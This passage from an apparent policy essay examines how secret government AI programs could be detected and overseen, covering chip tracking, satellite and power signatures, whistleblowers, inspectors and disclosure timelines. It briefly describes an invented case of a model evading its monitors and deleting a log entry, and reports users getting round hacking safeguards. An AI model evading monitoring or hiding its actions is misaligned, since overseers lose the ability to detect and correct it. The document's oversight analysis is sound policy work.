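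The government has shown that it can respond within days when officials believe there is a danger and it comes from a company's model rather than the government's own. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, reportedly after officials learned that users could get around the safeguards against using them for hacking. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. The department partly lifted the ban two weeks later, once Anthropic had made progress on the safeguards.

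They may be less eager when the danger comes from their own program. The institute wants the reports partly so that the government can have the best hacking tools for itself. That is a reasonable aim for a security agency, but it makes the agency an interested party, and the order does not require the NSA to submit its own models to an outsider.

### Detection from outside

An outsider without help from insiders can look for the hardware. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well searching for hardware would work for enforcing an international agreement on AI. They relied largely on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

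Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It had matched just 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it had looked only at large facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others. That would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, far more than a secret program would need.

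How easily a building stands out depends on its size, which they measure in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of facility | Power needed | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

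One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records can also miss small sites, since a load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it, though Koopmanschap and Barten think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

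*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make the chips, and inspectors could count them when they arrive at a data centre. Tracking chips also helps when a developer splits one training run among several small sites, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

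A secret American program might not need a hidden building, because an agency could rent part of a commercial data centre or use a publicly known government one. Satellite images would show the same roof and cooling equipment whether the chips inside were forecasting the weather or attacking a foreign bank. Running a finished model for a narrow task also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a model used to pick names for a watch list might have almost no detectable effect on a site's power use.

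Research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. But ideas that work on a small scale often fail on a large one, so a program would eventually need more computing power to advance the frontier.

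Changes in what researchers do can reveal a secret program that watching buildings would miss. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models, so tracking where they go is feasible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Someone today might similarly notice twenty well-known AI researchers leaving their jobs in the same month and publishing nothing afterwards.

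From his clue, Flyorov could infer that the program existed, but not what accidents it had or how the Americans planned to use the bomb. To learn about harm, somebody has to talk to the people inside or read their records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for this, because they can be used to test many kinds of claims and have plenty of precedent. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial crime. The agency offers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

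Scher also proposes permanent inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector with access to a model's logs could see the first sign of danger on the day it appeared, which no satellite could do. But these proposals are for an international agreement to restrict AI research, and they depend on governments agreeing to let inspectors in, which an agency hiding a program from its own public has not done.

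### Cleared overseers or the public

Telling a cleared overseer has advantages over telling the public. An engineer can hand over logs without risking prison, and the overseer can ask questions that would be dangerous to discuss publicly. Inspectors general can begin work the same day, and congressional committees can threaten a program's budget. The CIA stopped testing drugs on unwitting people after its inspector general objected in 1963, twelve years before the public heard about the tests.

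The case for secrecy is also stronger for AI than for many older scandals. A full account of how a model evaded its monitors might help someone build another that does the same, whereas the public could learn about MKUltra without learning how to do anything new. The California Legislature kept incident reports confidential because releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make reports more honest, since companies and agencies would have a reason to write down fewer worries if every one were made public.

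But an overseer who knows about a danger may not be able to do much about it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, knew about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping by July 2003, when he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the program because the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The program continued, and in March 2004 leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI threatened to resign over it. President Bush then changed parts of it, but the public didn't learn about it until The New York Times published its story in December 2005.

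AI would make Rockefeller's problem worse. A lawyer can read a surveillance order, but understanding why a model deleted a log entry may take specialists, computing power and access to the model. Notifying only eight congressional leaders would be quick, but few of them could judge what they had heard. It would be better to let each committee keep a few cleared AI experts ready before any alarm, to avoid spending three months bringing them in afterward.

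Some channels also lack independence. Inspectors general work inside the government they inspect, and the president can dismiss them, as Trump dismissed Atkinson. Members of Congress are more independent, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In June 2026, Senator Warner revealed at a public hearing that an AI tool had broken into classified systems. Such disclosures are rare, perhaps because members who reveal secrets can lose access to later ones.

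One compromise is to announce the danger but withhold the method, as the NSA did in its cryptography warning of December 2026. This worked briefly in July 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to the right website. Software makers had already prepared a fix, and Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them guessed the flaw within two weeks. That exposed operators who were waiting for the full explanation before installing the fix.

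Knowing that a result is possible and roughly where to look can give a rival most of what it needs. Repeating an AI result may also take a comparable model and months of computing, which would give defenders more time than Kaminsky got. But one estimate puts the Chinese laboratories only 90 days behind, and if rivals are that close, defenders might not get much more time than he did.

The compromise works best when outsiders have to fix something themselves, as they did in 2008. An agency can switch off a dangerous classified model without anyone's help, so a public statement is useful mainly as pressure on officials who refuse, and it doesn't need technical detail for that. In the invented example, the agency could have announced in June that one of its models had evaded monitoring in March, that the inspector general had the logs, and that two committees had received them. That would have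 given the public a date, a kind of danger and the names of people to question, without explaining how the model evaded monitoring. The leaks about employees' fears in November 2026 mostly did not provide those details.

If the program's existence was secret, even such a short statement would reveal to rivals that the agency has a model capable of this. Sometimes the harm from revealing that will be too great. The agency shouldn't be the only judge of that, since it would also be deciding whether to publish its own failure. One solution is a fixed schedule in which the committees receive the complaint within the existing 21 days and a statement without the method follows 30 days later, unless the committees, not the agency, vote to delay it. This would take 51 days, leaving four weeks of the 79 for somebody to notice the danger and for specialists to begin checking it.
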